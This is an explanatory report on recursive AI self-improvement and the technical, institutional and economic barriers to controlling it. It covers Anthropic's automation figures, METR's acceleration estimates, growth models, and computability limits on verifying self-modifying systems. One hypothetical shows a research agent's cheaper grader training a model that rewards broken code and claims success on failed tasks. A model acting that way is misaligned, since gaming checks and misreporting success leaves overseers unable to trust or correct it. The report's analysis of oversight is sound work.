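# Barriers to Controlling Self-Improving AI: Technical, Institutional and Economic Obstacles to Oversight

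## What does it mean for AI to improve itself, and for people to control it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

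The argument requires not only a very clever machine but also that each gain in ability produce a large enough gain in the next round, even as the remaining problems get harder. In a simple model of this feedback, the ability A of AI systems grows at the rate dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly present ability feeds back into research. If p is below 1, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With p = 2, for instance, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting ability, and A becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kA₀).

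Growth of that last kind is hyperbolic, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as possible in principle. They add that in finite systems frictions usually bend the curve into an S-shape long before any singularity, and that nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research. They estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. AI that does AI research can feed back into this growth directly by improving algorithms, but its effect on the supply of chips and electricity is much slower and less certain.

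People often discuss RSI together with transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. But a company could automate much of its own research before AI had much effect on the outside world, and AI could transform an economy without designing its successor.

### How a frontier model is made

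A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Work on a new model begins with research ideas, such as a different way to filter training text. Staff turn these ideas into code, test them on small models, and discard most of them. They use the remaining ideas in pretraining, the long and expensive run in which a neural network adjusts its weights (many billions of numerical parameters) to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another model.

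Evaluators next test what the model can do and look for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. The company's staff often start using the model before the public does. This internal deployment completes the self-improvement loop, because staff use the new model while building the next one.

The most detailed account of how much of this work AI already does comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has an obvious interest in the subject. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also fixes problems in the systems used for training. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the obscure debugging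 flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that the same job would take a person two to three days.

AI is well suited to experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having Claude speed up the training code for a small model without breaking it. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52 times figure as a real-world training speedup. In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to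 full-size models.

People still make most decisions about what research to pursue. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

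### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for very different activities. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what each system improves and who checks the improvement.

A program can rewrite its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Newer experimental systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test each rewrite instead. Both kinds of system change code written as text, so a person can compare each new version line by line with the previous one.

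An agent can improve its own tools or memory. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action and observes the result until a stopping condition is met. Its harness is everything around the model, including its instructions, tools and stored notes. If an agent records which command fixed a broken program and looks up the note a week later, it has become better at its job without any change to its weights. This kind of change is fairly easy to inspect because people can read and edit the harness. It differs little from self-rewriting code, since the code that such agents rewrite is largely their own harness.

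A company can use its models to build the next model. Agents write code and run experiments, staff choose among the results, and eventually a training run produces new weights, which are then used to help develop the next model. As Chen and colleagues put it, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". Current policy is mainly about this company-wide loop, because frontier developers already run it and because nobody can read the resulting weights the way they can read a program. Deleting one rogue program would not end the loop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to work out governance for such systems, expects recursive self-improvement to build up through many compounding gains, with no single moment of arrival.

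Full RSI is the far end of the company loop, where AI designs and builds its successors without meaningful human involvement. Anthropic sometimes reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for this end point, so it can report both that Claude writes most of the company's code and that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Some public disputes over whether RSI "has started" arise because people use the term differently.

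### What it means for Claude to "lead"

There are many degrees of automation between a person typing every line of code and full recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposed a scale for them. It divided AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for trouble, and rated each task from 0 to 5.

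| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps with the odd lookup or with polishing a write-up; the work goes on as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
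| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first set of figures from applying the scale to itself, in a post accompanying its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the measured work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

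According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's contribution on a scale whose inventors call their own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The exact figure deserves little weight, though the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of grading alone.

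The 26% figure records a change in the human job. At level 4 a person still approves the output, by definition, but the rating does not show whether that person understood it. The figure does not mean that Claude is a quarter of the way to building its successor, or that research goes 26% faster. Speed is a separate quantity, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined from inside the company.

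### What control requires

Oversight is people's ability to know what an AI system or its developer is doing and to judge it. Control is oversight plus the power to stop, correct or limit that activity. A regulator that receives every incident report but cannot forbid anything has oversight without control. In the conceptual preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers and governments to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure either one, and that control can remain adequate as the gap widens if the safeguards were stronger than necessary to begin with.

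To control a self-improving process, people have to see that a change is happening, understand what it will do, decide in time, and enforce their decision. A hypothetical change to a training recipe shows how each of these steps can fail.

Suppose a developer asks a research agent to speed up reinforcement learning. The existing grader runs a full set of tests on every program the model writes, which is slow. The agent proposes replacing it with a small model that reads each program and estimates whether it would pass. The two graders agree in 98% of cases, and training takes a fifth less time. In the other 2%, the new grader gives good marks to programs that look finished but do not work. A model trained against this grader for weeks gets better at writing such programs, and that model will help write the next training recipe.

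First, somebody has to notice the proposal. It arrives among thousands of others, labelled as an efficiency gain. Another AI system reviews it, and nobody responsible for safety hears of it. Outsiders know even less. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the laboratories have automated or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Giving outsiders access does not fully solve this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw extensive private data at Anthropic for its October assessment and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

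Suppose an engineer does open the proposal. The code and the agent's summary of the savings are both correct. The problem is the effect that 2% will have over weeks of training, which inspecting the finished weights will not reveal. Ordinary tests may also miss it if they too reward work that looks complete. Obstacles of this kind are technical and would remain even if everyone involved were honest, well funded and in no hurry.

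Three weeks later an evaluator finds that the new model claims success on tasks it has failed. Someone must already have decided whether such a finding is enough to halt training, and who can order the halt. The Institute for Security and Technology sees broad agreement that RSI is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the answer may have mattered little in this case. But the review came nearly four months after 15 July, and Anthropic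 estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every four months. These obstacles are institutional, in that overseers lack a workable rule, or the staff, access and legal powers to apply one quickly.

Suppose, finally, that the company decides to drop the grader. By then the model has written code for other projects and generated training data for its successor, so deleting the grader would not remove its influence. That would require retraining, which takes months and a great deal of money, while a rival keeps using the faster method. A government could order every developer on its territory to stop, but a developer abroad could continue. If the company has already published the weights, nobody can recall them. These economic and geopolitical obstacles can block a decision even when everyone involved thinks it is correct.

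Real cases will often involve more than one family of obstacles. A reviewer who approves code without checking it properly because there is too much of it faces a technical problem, but also an economic one, since the company could have produced less code. The four requirements also depend on one another. A regulator that sees everything can do little if it cannot issue orders, and its orders achieve little if nobody can tell whether the company obeyed. Spending money on one obstacle may therefore achieve almost nothing while another remains, and any ranking of the obstacles must account for this.

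## How fast is AI speeding up its own development, and how well can that be measured?

An acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period. If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, the factor is 2. The number depends heavily on the choice of scale and baseline. It also doesn't identify the cause of a speedup, which could be that AI is doing the company's research or that the company hired more people and bought more chips. Outsiders rarely have the data to calculate it. Anthropic is a partial exception because it let METR examine its internal records.

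### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, the computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes and internal surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

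On 5 November, METR published its conclusions, with heavy redactions by Anthropic. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a checkable answer.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on the same scale. Anthropic's version includes private benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly.

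AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost all were near 2.

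The estimate relies on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Anthropic's own figure, published in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, was a factor of 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

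### Is the line really steeper?

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would make its own trend steeper without any change in the field's pace. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so the comparison understates how good Anthropic's models are.

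The technology writer Ramez Naam had made the catching-up argument in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. He converted the score to Epoch's public scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, replied that Claude still had whatever weaknesses had held down its earlier scores, so catching up was itself a break in the trend. Catching up is also a less convincing explanation once a company is ahead. According to Rodriguez, the three unreleased models are better than any the public has seen, although rivals may have stronger unreleased models too. She adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

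The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by different reasoning. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Anthropic's figures give his view some support. Its earlier frontier models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, scored only about 1 point above the trend.

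But a one-off jump cannot be the full explanation. If nothing else had changed, later models would have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point, and including them would tend to lower the fitted slope. Including the three newest models raised the estimate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also replies to Ord that the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that was not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously, but readers have to trust its judgement on this.

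METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. An analysis by Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration of similar size. On three of four measures, reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly 2 to 3 times as steep as that of other models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. At the time, developers were using more computation to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. A new training method can evidently double the slope of a capability trend, so a doubling alone does not show that AI is doing the research.

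There is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up. A factor of 2 is a reasonable central estimate for the company, but 1.4 may be closer for the field as a whole.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this number substantially uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raises that to 2 times. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

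The argument is largely by elimination. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A burst of hiring, a new store of data or a single research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for so long.

Interviews with staff are consistent with this. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

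The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. The trend steepened around October 2025, when Claude could already write code for hours without help, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at that time. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and reported that AI had not helped them significantly. For METR's 80% figure to be right, AI must have become the main cause within about a year, while the effect of the original causes faded. This is possible, since Claude's share of the work grew quickly over the same months, but it is a more complicated explanation than progress doubling because AI learned to code.

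The finding about compute also implies that a twofold acceleration is harder to achieve than it sounds. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the growth estimates of Genewein and colleagues imply that better algorithms supply about 45% of normal progress. Algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the total while hardware and investment grow as before. This is a rough calculation from industry-wide figures, and the logarithmic assumption may be wrong. If the calculation holds, either Anthropic's research on algorithms has sped up much more than twofold, or the benchmark index exaggerates the gain.

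### How a twelvefold gain for staff becomes a twofold gain for the company

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

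METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) made similar complaints in an earlier review, published in May, of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, given its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

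But even if the figure of 12 were exactly right, a twofold gain for the company would be unsurprising. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster:

overall speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a research project used to take 100 days and AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast (f = 0.5, s = 12), those 50 days shrink to about 4. The other 50 days do not change, so the project now takes about 54 days, an overall speedup of 1.85. The speedup could not exceed 2 however fast the AI became, because the other half of the work would still take 50 days.

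If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work (f = 0.9), the project takes 17.5 days instead of 100, with 10 days for the work AI can't speed up and 7.5 for the rest. The overall speedup is 5.7 times. Those 10 days might go to waiting for a training run to finish, waiting for scarce chips, or deciding what to try next, a task at which Anthropic found Claude still well behind people.

With s fixed at 12, an overall speedup of 2 requires AI to accelerate about 55% of the original work. A speedup of 3.2, the figure for algorithms above, requires 75%. Raising the share from 50% to 90% would make research about three times faster, even if AI got no better at the tasks it had already sped up. A company could therefore see modest acceleration for a long time and then a sharp rise as AI took over the last slow steps.

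Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same set of tasks, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster. A researcher who used to test one idea a week may now test twelve. She would have tested the most promising one anyway, and the other eleven are worth less, so the value of her work rises less than twelvefold. These diminishing returns can also reduce a twelvefold gain to a twofold one, but their implications for the future are very different from those of Amdahl's law.

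### Will the loop fade or explode?

A one-time doubling of the pace would make the line on an index such as AECI twice as steep but still straight, whereas in an explosion the line would keep getting steeper.

A simple growth model shows what decides between the two. Let A be the ability of AI systems and R the amount of research effort. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · Rᶫ · A⁻ᵇ

where c is a constant. The exponent l measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology advances.

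If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to its ability, A can replace R. The growth rate is then c · A^(l − b), which gives the equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ again, with p = 1 + l − b. The loop therefore explodes if l is larger than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if l is smaller, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

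The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the research. Suppose human effort stays constant and a 1% rise in AI ability increases total research effort by only a%, where a runs from 0 (AI contributes nothing) to 1 (AI does everything). The exponent in the growth rate then becomes a·l − b. The table shows the first three doublings of ability for l = 0.6 and b = 0.3, assuming the first takes a year. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows the right ones for AI research.

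| AI's weight in research (a) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 13.3 months | 14.8 months | The loop fades |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Growth is exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | The loop explodes |

In this example, the feedback loop fades when AI does a little of the research and becomes explosive when AI does all of it, even though the technology is the same. Evidence of weak feedback today therefore cannot rule out strong feedback later, and a large acceleration today does not prove that the loop will sustain itself.

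The published figures are compatible with two explanations for the gap between the twelvefold and twofold estimates. If the whole gap comes from diminishing returns, so that 12 times the research effort yields only twice the progress, then l is about 0.28, because 12 to the power of 0.28 is roughly 2. In that case, the loop would fade even under full automation unless ideas became harder to find very slowly. But if the gap arises because half of the work is still done at human speed, as in Amdahl's law, progress could speed up sharply once AI takes over that half.

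METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

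Some forecasters expect the loop to strengthen quickly. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and changed his mind substantially after reading METR's findings. These reactions show how far the result departed from informed expectations, but they don't independently confirm it because they rest on the same assessment.

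### Evidence that the loop is weak

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is the main empirical challenge to popular forecasts. It compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The forecasts extrapolate from the length of benchmark tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the gap is widening.

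He attributes the difference to how people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones that take up most of a researcher's time. METR accepts a similar point about its own estimate, noting that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement.

Naam's data and METR's conclusion can both be right. Naam uses little Anthropic data, because the company has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. He also measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, not how fast a company's research is moving. Progress that falls short of an aggressive forecast may still be faster than it was in 2024. And a company can gain a great deal from AI that handles only short tasks, if people are good at dividing their work into them.

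Naam's data are a more serious problem for the claim that AI will soon improve itself without human help. To design its successor, an AI has to manage long, ill-defined projects without being given a way to score its work. Naam finds AI weakest at such projects, and Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement on them still lags behind people's. Rodriguez points out that benchmarks can also understate AI's progress. She notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

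The case that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research draws on a year of scores, internal records and interviews. It is considerably stronger than the case that the speedup will sustain itself, which depends on exponents that nobody has measured and on a kind of work that AI does not yet do well.

### How Anthropic's own judgement moved

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI-driven research produces two years of progress in one year. In three months, the company went from saying it was below this threshold to saying it had met it.

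In mid-August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that its AI models had not caused the speedup of 2025, but believed that they had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

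METR read the unredacted report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Benchmark data could not have settled the matter, because the statistical uncertainty was as wide as 1.5 to 2.8.

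By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a prospectus setting out the risks for investors. It changed the relevant paragraph twice in just over two weeks, as Zinner traces:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
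- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It dropped an earlier line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in it that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

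In the prospectus, Anthropic gave a reason for its difficulty, writing that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". These change only after the thing they measure has changed. Benchmark trends lag because a company has to do the research, train a model with the results and test it before any improvement appears in the scores.

If Anthropic's research had doubled in speed on 1 January, a model that finished training the previous December would not reflect the change. At the company's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, a model that captured three months of doubled progress would score only 3.4 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview had already scored further above the trend than that, and Anthropic credited its gains to human research. A single high score would therefore not be convincing. The company would need several more models, each helping to build the next, and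 probably many more months to distinguish a faster trend from a lucky run.

A decision based on expectations avoids this delay, which is why Anthropic's policy allows one. But outsiders cannot easily check such a decision, because it depends on assumptions about models that do not yet exist rather than on a benchmark trend that an evaluator can recalculate. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. In the filing, it did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

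McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing on 30 November that AI still could not build its successor but might do so "in the near future". This fits the November filing. Anthropic now regards its research as dramatically accelerated but does not regard it as autonomous.

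### Measures that could give earlier warning

Some measures change sooner than benchmark trends because they track the research itself. They tend to be easier to collect but harder to interpret.

| Measure | Public figure for Anthropic | When it changes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times (October 2026) | Within weeks of a new model's arrival | Whether the company as a whole moves faster |
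| AI's share of merged code | More than 80% (May 2026) | As staff change how they work | How much the code is worth |
| Number of AI agents at work | About 30,000 at once on the most-used internal platform (August 2026) | As staff change how they work | Whether the agents' work matters |
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% (August 2026) | As staff hand over tasks | How much faster research becomes |
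| Computation needed to reach a fixed result | Not public | When experiments finish | Whether gains in small models carry over to large ones |
| Benchmark trend | 1.9 times the earlier rate (October 2026) | After the company has trained and tested several models | The cause, and progress on work that is hard to score |

The amount of computation needed to reach a fixed result is probably the most useful of these, since it measures what research on algorithms is supposed to deliver and does not require a finished frontier model. METR saw Anthropic's records of it. Such records are among the most commercially sensitive data a developer has, because they show how well its methods work.

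Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish figures comparable to its own, according to Business Today. Without a standard method, two companies could both report that AI leads 26% of their research even if one had automated far more of it than the other. Trends within one company would be more informative, provided it used the same tasks and grader each time.

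## Can a system that changes itself be proved safe in advance?

If AI shortens the time between one model and the next, staff have less time to examine each change. A proof could make up for some of that lost time. If a developer could prove before adopting a change that the changed system would do no harm, it would have much less to watch for afterwards. Engineers already use a method called formal verification on some software, such as systems that schedule trains. They write down exactly what the program must do and then prove that its code does it.

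### Why no checker can judge every program

The best-known argument against doing the same for a very capable AI comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem.

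Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, H, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then, once T has finished, does something harmful.
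3. H reaches the harmful step only if T stops. So H harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Give H to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

The argument applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is also such a property, so no general test could show for certain that it had arrived.

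They extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, so a box that never let the machine do anything would not qualify, even though it would prevent all harm. Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They write that even in the best case, a checker will have some error rate, which could be arbitrarily small but not zero.

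In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint of the same paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues acknowledged that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and trust them for practical purposes. They doubted that this trust would extend to a superintelligence, because software that learns is harder to predict, but they accepted that computability theory cannot settle the question.

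### What it costs to accept only checkable programs

A few weeks after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the theorem but notes that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, researchers have proved that a particular operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

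The reply is correct. Turing's result rules out a checker that always answers "safe" or "harmful" and is always right, but not one that sometimes answers "cannot tell" and is otherwise always right. A developer that adopted only changes marked "safe" would never adopt a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm was right, but it would reject many harmless and useful ones.

Tighter restrictions make a system easier to check but limit what it can do. If an agent may only choose among twenty approved settings for a training run, staff can check all twenty, but the agent will never invent a better training method. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs because, they say, people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, and solving these requires a general programming language and rich information about the world. Their objection is about usefulness,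 though, and a developer could decide to accept a less useful system.

The halting problem is not the main difficulty with today's models. A typical language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and developers can cap the number of tokens, so the program always stops. In principle, one could check it by trying every possible input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of only ten tokens, which is too many to test. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice even when no theorem forbids predicting them.

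### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) takes the strict approach to its limit by describing a machine that rejects every change to itself that it cannot prove useful. The machine's initial program has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms, or statements it takes as given, that describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

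The searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than keeping the current program. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Keeping the current program includes the option of searching for longer, so the machine switches only if it has proved that holding out for a better rewrite would give lower utility. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal.

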